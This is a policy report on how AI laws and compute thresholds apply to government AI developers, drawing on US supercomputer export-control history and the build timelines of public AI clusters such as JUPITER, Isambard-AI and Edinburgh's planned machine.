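### The position in December 2026

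The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers had these duties before then, but the Commission could not fine them. Its powers apply to public as well as private providers, within the limits described above.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as licensing in effect, and reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These measures concern companies and their releases, and do not create a legal duty for a public laboratory to report a training run.

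Congress has three main proposals before it, and none is law. The most detailed public text is the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) introduced on July 23. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November. The July text defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. An entity need not be a company, so a public laboratory that offered its model to outside users might be covered. But the model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably exclude a model that only a foreign ministry uses.

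The FRONTIER Act would create a new under secretary of commerce to receive registrations and incident reports. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the basic duties have no minimum revenue and start on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. This would suit public laboratories better than the state laws do. The stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, which must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the bill does not explain whether a government grant counts as revenue. Like SB 53, the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

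Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That is a weak check on governments, which have less reason than companies to release the models they train. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". An overseer would need such tests before internal use to check a state developer. The draft would also let federal officials limit how fast developers increase the "inputs" to frontier models, which could include compute. However, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the draft as a law for "frontier labs" and does not mention models that governments develop.

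All three bills would rely on the Commerce Department, which would have little power over the Defense Department because both secretaries answer to the same president.

| Law or proposal | Status | Compute threshold | Who is covered | Government developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | "public authority, agency or other body" | Covered if they place a model on the market; military use excluded |
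| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | "person" | Uncertain; federal laboratories out of reach |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 10^26 | "person" | Uncertain; academic research and Empire AI exempt |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | "companies" (for models) | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | 10^26 | "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce | Possibly covered if they offer a model to others |

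### One model for the public and for a ministry

Under the earlier assumptions, a public research center in an EU country would need all of JUPITER for about two months to train a model with 5×10^25 FLOP.

If the center plans to release the model openly, the AI Act probably applies, because the center is a public body developing a general-purpose model and an open release makes it available to anyone in the EU. The model is at five times the threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The center must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not when a model poses systemic risk. The center could use the process described by Taylor Wessing to try to convince the Commission that its model is harmless despite its size. It could also claim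 the research exemption, but that claim would be weak once businesses and the public could use the model.

The American laws would not apply even if thousands of Californians downloaded the model, because its training compute of 5×10^25 operations is half their threshold of 10^26. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same threshold.

If the center trains the same model on the same chips only for its country's defense ministry, it does not have to notify the Commission, because the model is not offered to the public and its purpose is exclusively military. This is open to some legal argument, since the exclusion mentions "AI systems" and not models, and a paid contract with the ministry might count as commercial supply. But a member state would certainly object that its national security is outside the Commission's authority, and the treaties support that view. The center would therefore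 have no duty under any of these laws to tell anyone outside its own government about the run.

The order of events also affects what the Commission learns and when. If the center releases the model first and the ministry adapts a copy later, the Commission will know about the original but not about the ministry's additional training. If the ministry gets the model first and the center later releases it, or the police start using it, the Act applies from that point, so the Commission learns about the training run long after it has finished.

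The American laws could apply to a larger run, but the result for the ministry would not change. An openly released model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP would exceed California's threshold. If California's courts counted the center as a "person", it would have to publish a transparency report, but it would not risk a fine unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's basic duties would probably apply too. Neither law would cover a model that stayed inside the ministry, since the ministry would neither release it in California nor use it in American commerce.

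### When a state reports to itself

Legislators could remove the military exclusions, but a ministry training a model would then report to a regulator in its own government. The regulator's budget and senior appointments may depend on the cabinet that ordered the training run, and any fine would only move public money between government accounts.

Secrecy makes this conflict of interest harder to correct. A defense ministry would classify its report, and the few officials cleared to read it might lack the expertise or independence to challenge it. Verification is already difficult with companies. SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the state's Department of Technology to consider definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" when it reviews the act. Outsiders can at least use a company's released model and compare its abilities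 with the compute the company reported, but they cannot do this with a ministry's secret model.

The main reply is that democratic governments face other checks. Parliaments approve budgets, auditors examine spending, and ministers have to answer questions. These checks can work against the executive, as the Government Accountability Office's decision against the Commerce Department on the AI Diffusion Rule shows. The European Court of Auditors examines EuroHPC's accounts every year. A cluster whose chips alone cost more than $500 million is hard to keep entirely out of a public budget.

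This reply is more convincing about buying a cluster than about using it. Once a ministry has the chips, another training run costs mainly electricity and staff time, and parliament doesn't vote on it. Auditors check whether officials spent money lawfully and usually have no reason to ask how many FLOP a model took. Intelligence spending is even more opaque. The US government publishes the total for its national intelligence program but not how much goes to computers. Some of the largest sovereign programs are also in countries without a strong parliament, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose federal council is largely advisory.

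Nuclear safety offers a partial solution. The US Energy Department long supervised the safety of its own nuclear weapons plants. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose staff have access to those plants and their classified records. The board can't shut a plant down, but it can make recommendations, which the energy secretary must respond to but may reject. A similar board for AI could compare a ministry's reports with the logs of its computers and warn parliament if they didn't match. That would give the country's citizens some assurance, but other governments would have to decide whether to trust the board or try to check for themselves.

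### Why a fixed threshold covers less over time

A compute threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute. SK Telecom's second national model outperformed its first with less training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5×10^25 FLOP in two years, well below the American thresholds. The largest training runs also keep growing, so more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer exceptional.

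Lawmakers can let officials adjust the compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and also designate a model below it if the model's abilities are comparable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is much less flexible. Officials must consider better algorithms when they review the threshold, but they may only raise it, not lower it. If smaller runs began to produce dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

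Training across several sites makes a model's total computation harder to verify. The laws count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it happens, so the legal threshold stays the same. But each data center's operator sees only its own part, and only the developer knows the total. If a company rents computing power, an authority can compare the company's figure with its cloud providers' bills, but a government that spreads the work over its own sites holds all the records itself. In a joint program of several countries, such as the coalition Leicht proposes, perhaps no single national authority would have the total.

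## Export controls on supercomputers, 1980s to 2000s

From the 1980s to the 2000s, the United States controlled exports of powerful computers and tried to check how buyers used them. Some of the most disputed buyers were government bodies, including a weather service and weapons laboratories. These controls are the closest precedent for overseeing sovereign compute programs, because American officials had to ask foreign states for access to computers they already had.

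### Licenses, limits and security plans

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984, the United States and Japan added an arrangement for supercomputers. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, explains that US officials approached Japan because it was the only other country that made them. Both governments agreed to sell supercomputers abroad only if the buyer denied access to citizens of the countries on CoCom's list. Without this condition, a Soviet scientist could have run military programs on a machine in a third country.

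Outside the US Defense Department, the world had 109 American-made supercomputers in 1985. Of these, 65 were in the United States, and the 44 abroad were few enough for officials to know each one.

The United States was slower than Japan to apply the rule at home. By August 1985, Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds, while scientists from the listed countries had used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours. When officials proposed banning such scientists from the US government's own machines, the Energy Department and the White House science office asked for more time, saying nobody had briefed them on the threat.

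Officials later defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating calculated from the hardware. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) set the threshold at 195 MTOPS. The United States and Japan would consult each other before any sale above that threshold to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern.

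From January 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, sorted countries into four tiers in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Western Europe, Japan, Canada and a few others were in Tier 1 and could buy computers of any speed without a license. Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, needed a license above 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East, civilian buyers needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. The United States refused almost all sales to Tier 4, seven countries including Iran and North Korea.

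For the more sensitive sales, the buyer also had to sign a security safeguard plan. The standard text, in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dates from the 2000s. The buyer promised to use the computer only for approved work, not to upgrade or move it without permission, and not to allow remote access without BIS authorization. Security staff had to monitor the machine around the clock, remove any program that broke the license conditions and keep usage logs for at least two years. US officials could inspect the site at short notice, read the logs and analyze the programs.

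As written, this rule went further than today's location checks because it let an inspector find out what the computer had been doing. It is still in force. The regulations, in a copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, require a signed plan with any license application for a high-performance computer bound for a Tier 3 country.

### The Cray sale to India

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. It had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union. Talks on safeguards were deadlocked for a year.

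In December 1986, negotiators reached a tentative agreement. Its terms were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. India had objected that both would infringe on its sovereignty. It had also shown interest in a Japanese machine, which gave it some bargaining power despite the agreement between the two suppliers. In March 1987, President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards were a satisfactory basis for the sale (National Security Archive, 1987).

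India sought a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor XMP-14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). The United States had therefore limited how much computing power India got, but not the technology it could examine. Gandhi accepted the offer and wrote to Reagan, in another letter in the National Security Archive, that he hoped for a quick upgrade.

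The computer went to NCMRWF, the national weather forecasting center in New Delhi, which dedicated it in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the computer was under "direct" US security until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports of American concessions, unless the United States gave up operating the computer but kept guards or monitors at the site.

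The best evidence of how the safeguards worked is an Indian newspaper report from May 1992, retold in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). According to the report, Indian engineers tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were turned away. Cray officials cited this as proof that the safeguards worked, though they had a commercial interest in saying so. The incident is evidence that access controls stopped at least one attempt at military use. None of these accounts alleges a successful diversion, but newspapers could not have reported one that went undetected.

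India also ordered a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built it, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992, when it was already building its own PARAM computers from ordinary processors. Gary Milhollin, who ran a nonproliferation group in Washington, said this vindicated American policy, since it had at least forced India to develop its own machine. A Cray executive complained that the government had created a competitor that no American safeguards covered.

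After the refusal, Digital Equipment Corporation shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in 1996, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

### How the limits rose

The table shows the limits for Tier 3 countries, such as China and India. The 1991 and 1994 limits predate the tiers. The figures come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

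| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | To prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Computers up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Computers up to 6,500 were too widely sold to control |
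| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Similar computers were available from foreign suppliers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same reason |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control existed |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Reportedly, new servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

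In 1993, the United States wanted to raise the limit under its joint arrangement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would go only to 1,500. President Clinton announced the 1996 limits before Japan had approved them. Because each government could undercut the other's controls, even an arrangement between two suppliers depended on continual bargaining.

Officials mostly justified the export limits by what computers were on the market rather than by how much computing power was dangerous. In 1999, the Commerce Department reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between militarily useful and harmless levels of computing power, according to a page now kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials therefore tried to set the limit just above what anyone could buy.

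Officials sometimes raised the limits too far. In testimony in 2000, the General Accounting Office (GAO) said it could not assess the 1999 limits because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Officials based the 2002 increase on the expectation that 32-processor servers would become common, but they did not. IT World Canada reported that GAO surveyed ten computer companies and found only one that had such a system.

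Raising the limit also removed safeguards. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a proposed sale that US officials first opposed because American inspectors could not enter the classified site. After the 1996 change, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead. The Wisconsin Project, Milhollin's group, campaigned for tighter controls, but its account quotes both a US official and Cray.

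### Visits to installed machines

The 1996 rule left exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. Commerce approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The exporters' records were incomplete. One company collected statements from its resellers instead of from the final users, and listed "resale" as the end use of several computers sold abroad.

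Several computers then reached military sites without a license. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid $8.5 million over computers sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Russia refused to return them, and after two years of negotiations it moved them to a new commercial computing center in the same closed city. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and China returned it in 1997. The United States could punish the seller, but it had to negotiate over the computers with the government that held them.

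Congress responded in the defense authorization act for 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and the department had to visit each computer after delivery. This required many more visits than before. GAO found that embassy staff had made only 20 in three years, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 in 1997.

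In September 1999, GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reported the first results. During fiscal year 1998, exporters had shipped 390 computers that required a visit. Commerce had checked 104 of them, or 27%, and reported that all the visits were favorable. This is weak evidence that buyers behaved well, because officials had not seen the other 286 machines and a visit usually established only that the computer was where it should be.

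The officials who made the visits had no special training in computers. Experts from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal what a machine was doing. Inspectors could have learned more from the computer's internal records, but GAO expected examining them to be costly and intrusive and to require specialists. Some licenses gave officials the right to read usage logs, arrive at short notice or monitor the computer remotely, but Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the security plans the exporter's responsibility.

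China allowed no visits before 1998. That June, it agreed to accept them, but critics described the visits that followed as erratic and incomplete. In January 2002, a Commerce official testified that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses. The backlog had reached about 700 visits, although some of the computers awaiting one were by then too slow to fall under the export controls. The Clinton administration had maintained that no country, including China, would accept unannounced visits.

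American allies also kept US inspectors out. Britain, Germany and France did the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington. GAO reported no problems with this arrangement, but it meant that the United States relied on each allied government's word about computers in its own country. This may be the most realistic precedent for sovereign programs in Europe.

### Why the controls declined

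There is little evidence that a larger number of state buyers weakened the controls, though it could have, since each new government would need its own negotiations over access. Of the computers American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997, 72% went to Tier 1 countries, where no license was required. China got 77 and India 19 without individual licenses. The number of governments that wanted supercomputers was not among the official reasons for raising the limits.

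The record much better supports the other explanation, that manufacturers and users had learned to assemble powerful machines from ordinary parts. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, supplied the main argument for the 1996 limits. It judged how controllable a computer was by its power, size, price, number of units sold, sales channels and ease of upgrading. Once resellers had sold several hundred or several thousand units of a model, its maker might no longer know where they were.

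Users could also add processors to a small machine after delivery or link several machines into a cluster. Each part could be below the limit even if the whole was above it. In 1999, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were clustering slower computers. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all recommended abandoning MTOPS as the basis for controls. In 2003, the government also lifted most controls on general-purpose processors, which were used to build clusters.

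This explanation needs qualifying because finished supercomputers still came from few suppliers. GAO criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. GAO's companion *Export Controls* report (1998) found that three Japanese companies competed with the American ones worldwide, while one German and one British company sold mainly in Europe. American exporters reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3, and China, India and Russia made only small numbers of weaker machines. Agencies gave GAO no evidence that these countries had illegally upgraded American computers.

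The controls were therefore still of some use in 1998, but cheap parts had made them look unlikely to last. The US government relaxed them before they became useless, under pressure from an industry that wanted the sales, and the end of the Cold War made this politically easier. Congress was less willing to relax them, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the notification and visit requirements.

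State buyers' sovereignty limited what inspectors could see from the beginning, when India was the only state buyer negotiating, and over a single computer. The number of state buyers did not break the system.

### How far AI chips resemble supercomputers

The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, argues that controls make sense only if important military work depends on the computers, rival countries are capable of doing that work, and the computers have features that make control possible.

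Substitutes are harder to find for AI chips than they were for 1990s supercomputers. The old controls applied to whole machines, but many companies made and sold the processors inside them. Current US rules apply to the chips themselves, most of which are designed by Nvidia and almost all of which are made by TSMC. A buyer who is refused an H100 cannot easily get a similar chip from a mass-market supplier.

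Ordinary processors are also harder to combine for AI training. On paper, about 84,000 of the processors in the 2024 iPad Pro would match the 3,200 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. But the processors would have to exchange updates to the model throughout the run, and over ordinary network links they would spend most of their time waiting. Supercomputer users had this problem too, but better software let them split many calculations across a network. If AI developers found a way to train large models over slow links, this advantage for overseers would shrink.

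Frontier AI installations are much easier to find than 1990s supercomputers, which fitted in a room. The 32,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days draw around 40 megawatts before cooling. But a cluster that could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time draws only about 4 megawatts, and an overseer might have trouble distinguishing it from an ordinary data center.

The clearest difference between the two cases is that nuclear weapons design depended less on supercomputers than frontier AI depends on computing power. A country designing its first nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers, according to an Energy Department study that GAO summarized, and more advanced designs depended heavily on data from nuclear tests. Refusing to sell a country a supercomputer therefore denied it something useful but rarely essential. Computing power is one of the main inputs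 to a frontier AI model, so a refusal has a much larger effect and gives a government more reason to resist or evade it.

Japan, the other main supplier of supercomputers, was an American ally that accepted the need for controls even when it disagreed about their level. Today's main alternative supplier, Huawei, is based in China, the country that American controls are chiefly meant to restrain. A similar agreement with China would need a different basis, such as a shared fear of what either country's AI might do.

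Falling hardware costs weaken oversight based on a fixed compute threshold more than they weaken oversight of the frontier. The computing power needed to design a given weapon stayed about the same while processors improved, so cheap machines eventually became powerful enough. Frontier training runs grow faster than chips improve, so they will need large installations as long as that continues. The EU's threshold, however, is a fixed number, 10^25 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size takes 3,200 H100s, but if chips keep getting 1.6 times faster every year, it will take about 300 chips after five years and about 30 after ten. Overseers would then have to look for clusters similar in size to the machines that made the MTOPS limits unworkable.

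## How long governments take to build with purchased chips

A government that wants its own AI cluster needs money, a site with enough power, a supplier, and several months to get the machine working. How long the whole process takes determines how much warning other countries get and how far behind the frontier the machine is when it opens. Seven government-backed projects took between one and almost ten years to go from announcement to service, with a median of 39 months. At the current pace, the compute used in frontier training runs grows almost two-hundredfold in 39 months, while the legal compute thresholds stay the same.

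### JUPITER, stage by stage

Germany's JUPITER has the most complete public timeline. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025), a talk by staff of the Jülich center, traces the project back to a national strategy from 2018. EuroHPC chose Jülich as the host in June 2022. The tender opened in January 2023, and a consortium of two European companies, ParTec and Eviden, won the contract in October. A small test system was running by May 2024, and the data center was in place by September. The main machine entered the world ranking of supercomputers in June 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated it in September, and it reached its target speed in November.

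More than two-thirds of that time had passed before anyone ordered the machine. The builders then took 23 months from the contract to the inauguration. They saved time by assembling the data center from prefabricated containers.

The start was slow partly because several governments shared the bill. EuroHPC JU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The tender also took a lot of preparation. Jülich's staff wrote 16 test programs based on real scientific work and seven technical ones, and ranked the bids mainly by how much work each machine would do over its lifetime for the money. This is a sensible way to spend public money, but it takes longer than ordering a standard product.

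A machine can be inaugurated before it is fully open. In December 2025, three months after JUPITER's inauguration, the first large scientific projects were still preparing their production runs, and a second section of the machine, with processors designed in Europe, had not yet arrived. The main section is now in regular use and ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Europe's second machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, four years after EuroHPC chose its host.

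JUPITER's €500 million budget covers the data center, operations and several years of electricity as well as the computer itself, according to heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*. The contract for hardware, software and services was €273 million, or about €11,400 for each of the 24,000 chips, which is little more than a third of the H100's launch price. At JUPITER's price per chip, the 3,200 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would cost about €36 million, so estimates from launch prices may overstate what a large public buyer pays.

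### Budgets and changes of government

Edinburgh's planned supercomputer shows how much time a project can lose before the tender. In March 2023, the UK's Conservative government announced £900 million for an exascale computer (one as fast as JUPITER) and a separate set of AI machines. Many scientists welcomed the plan (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). In October 2023, the government chose the University of Edinburgh as the host and said the machine would start operating in 2025.

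The University of Edinburgh spent £31 million on a new wing for the supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. Labour then won the July 2024 general election, and on August 2 the new government withdrew the £800 million promised for the project, saying its predecessor had not budgeted for it. Ten months later, the government reversed its decision and offered up to £750 million, according to *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing center.

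The revived project has already missed its planned tender date. The official procurement record shows that the buyer, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), planned to issue the tender in February 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026). UKRI abandoned the public process on July 30, after deciding that national security considerations exempted the contract from procurement law. EPCC (2026) reports that a procurement began at the end of July. It expects a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028, which would be five years after the first announcement.

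Even this date looks tight. The builders had completed the steel frame by September 2026. In *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), EPCC expects them to finish in autumn 2027, although a contract notice reposted by Stotles gives them until December 17 of that year. JUPITER's engineers needed nine months to get from a finished data center to a first appearance in the rankings. Edinburgh's would have three to six months, unless they can start installing the computer while construction continues.

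The Treasury, an election and the tender delayed the project, rather than any shortage of land or electricity. The site has had a 30-megavolt-ampere power supply since December 2020, enough for the new machine, which will draw up to 24 megawatts. UKRI closed the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than a year before its successor is due. EPCC's director called that decision inexplicable.

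The national security exemption also affects oversight, because foreign observers can normally learn from public tenders what a government is buying, from whom and for how much. The last public notice for Edinburgh gives a budget of £300 million to £330 million for the computer itself, but UKRI does not have to publish the usual notices about the contract it signs. If other governments treat AI hardware the same way, overseers will lose one of their easiest sources of information.

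### Tenders with many parties

EuroHPC's more recent projects suggest that tenders aren't getting faster. EuroHPC took 16 months to go from choosing JUPITER's host to signing the contract. The same step took about 21 months for LUMI-AI, a new AI supercomputer in Finland. EuroHPC selected the Finnish site in December 2024, and Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reported the choice of supplier on September 1, 2026.

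A shortage of cash doesn't explain this, since the European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC held a cash surplus of €904.7 million at the end of 2024. EuroHPC had committed only 22% of that year's infrastructure budget under one of its main EU funding programs, down from 89% the year before. According to the auditors, this was because it moved resources to a new priority, the "AI factories" that include LUMI-AI, and canceled or postponed other investments. It was also understaffed, with 14 of 39 new posts still vacant a year after it should have filled them all.

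Member states were also slow to contribute. By the end of 2024 they had provided 5% of what they were supposed to under the 2021–2027 budget, while the EU had provided 29%. Member states' actual spending is probably higher, because the 5% leaves out what they pay directly to contractors.

The EU's "AI gigafactories" would be much larger, with about 100,000 chips each. The European Commission announced them in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest by June. It then had to change the regulation that governs EuroHPC, and didn't open the call for bids until July 30, 2026, more than 17 months after the announcement. By then the plan had grown from four or five sites to seven. Public funding is expected to exceed €10 billion, with another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), but the EU had committed only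 about €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Commission wants the sites to be working by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*). If LUMI-AI's 21 months are typical, some of them might not have a hardware contract by then.

South Korea, by contrast, struggled to attract bidders. In September 2024, its government proposed a national AI computing center owned jointly with private companies. Two calls for bids, in May and June 2025, attracted no one. The terms gave the public side 51% of the shares, allowed it to make the companies buy those shares back, and pushed them to use Korean chips. After the government dropped these conditions, a consortium led by Samsung SDS made the only bid in October 2025. It plans to have 15,000 chips by 2028 at a site on the southwest coast, whereas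 the original plan was to open the center in 2027. The companies evidently cared about who would control the center and bear the losses, so the government gave up some sovereignty to get it built.

### Waiting for the chips

Two American supercomputers took years to build, even with a single owner, secure funding and experienced staff. The US Department of Energy announced Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2019. It became the first official exascale computer in May 2022 and opened fully to scientists in April 2023, 47 months after the announcement. The department had ordered AMD processors that did not exist yet, and AMD launched them in November 2021.

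Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, had the same problem, but much worse. The department ordered it from Intel in April 2015 for $200 million, for delivery in 2018. Intel canceled the processor planned for it. The department then asked for a far more powerful machine, signed a new contract worth more than $500 million in 2019, and waited again when Intel's next chip was late. Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025, almost ten years after the original order.

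This cause of delay matters less for an AI cluster, whose buyer can order chips already in mass production. It remains a risk for governments that want to promote their own chip industry. The missing section of JUPITER, for example, was the one with European processors.

India's cabinet approved the National Supercomputing Mission in March 2015, with ₹45 billion for more than 70 machines over seven years. The cabinet wanted Indian firms to assemble and later design an increasing share of the hardware. The first machine opened at a university in Varanasi in February 2019. By March 2025, ten years after approval, the mission had installed 34 machines with a combined speed of about 35 petaflops, less than a twentieth of the roughly 1,000 petaflops that Europe's JUPITER achieves alone.

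### What the fast projects have in common

Of the newly built machines in this group, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol took the least time to build. The UK government confirmed its funding in late 2023, and the first 168 chips were in place by early 2024, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The main site was a car park on June 3, 2024. Exactly a year later it held a 5-megawatt facility with another 5,280 chips, as the university's *Speed in every sense* (2025) documents with photographs. Regular users started in August 2025, about 21 months after the funding was confirmed. The university says machines of this size usually take three to five years.

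One national government paid for Isambard-AI, and Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* puts the government's share at £225 million. One university ran the project on a site it already used. The university chose a standard Hewlett Packard Enterprise system and housed it in what look like four large shipping containers, with no offices or toilets. The chips, the same model as JUPITER's, were already on sale. The project's modest size also helped it finish quickly, since a 5-megawatt site is much easier to connect to the grid than Edinburgh's 30-megawatt one.

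An existing site helps only if the purchase follows quickly. The same government announced Isambard-AI and the Edinburgh machine in the same year, and both host universities had a suitable site and experienced staff. Isambard-AI was funded and ordered before the 2024 election, while Edinburgh's machine was still an unfinished plan that a new government could cancel at little cost.

Governments can go faster still by paying for chips that companies already have. India did this with its second program, the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. The government asked Indian cloud companies to offer capacity, and it subsidized the researchers and startups that used it. The booking portal opened in March 2025, and the companies had offered about 38,000 chips by late that year. The US government was quicker with a pilot program for researchers, which started in January 2024,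 three months after President Biden ordered it. The pilot combined existing public supercomputers with donated cloud services. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that it offered the equivalent of only about 5,000 H100s.

Rented and pooled chips are spread over many sites and users, so they are a poor substitute for a cluster when training a large model.

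Canada is funding private data centers and also planning a national supercomputer of its own. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, and in December 2024 the government divided the money among private data centers, public machines and subsidies for users. One of the first grants, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI company Cohere, which planned to use a new data center in Ontario run by the American company CoreWeave. That site was due to open in 2025. The national supercomputer is much further from completion.

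### Twelve projects compared

In the table, the in-service date is when a project's first regular users could start or, for JUPITER, when it was inaugurated. For programs with several machines, the date is for the first one. Dates for unfinished projects are official targets.

| Project | Announced | Money committed | In service (months from announcement) | Chips | Cost | Operator | Changes to the plan |
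|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Late 2023 | Late 2023 | August 2025 (21) | 5,448 Nvidia | £225m | University of Bristol | None of importance |
| Edinburgh, UK | March 2023 | June 2025 | Target early 2028 (60) | Not yet chosen | Up to £750m | University of Edinburgh | Canceled 2024, revived 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | June 2022 | October 2023 | September 2025 (39) | About 24,000 Nvidia | €500m | Jülich research center | Section with European chips late |
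| AI gigafactories, EU | February 2025 | About €1bn by July 2026 | Target mid-2028 (40) | About 100,000 per site | €30bn planned | Not yet chosen | From 4–5 sites to 7 |
| National Supercomputing Mission, India | March 2015 | March 2015 | February 2019 (47) | Mostly ordinary processors | ₹45bn | Universities and institutes | 34 of 70 machines by 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | March 2024 | March 2025 (12) | About 38,000, mixed | ₹104bn for whole mission | Indian cloud companies | Original goal was 10,000 chips |
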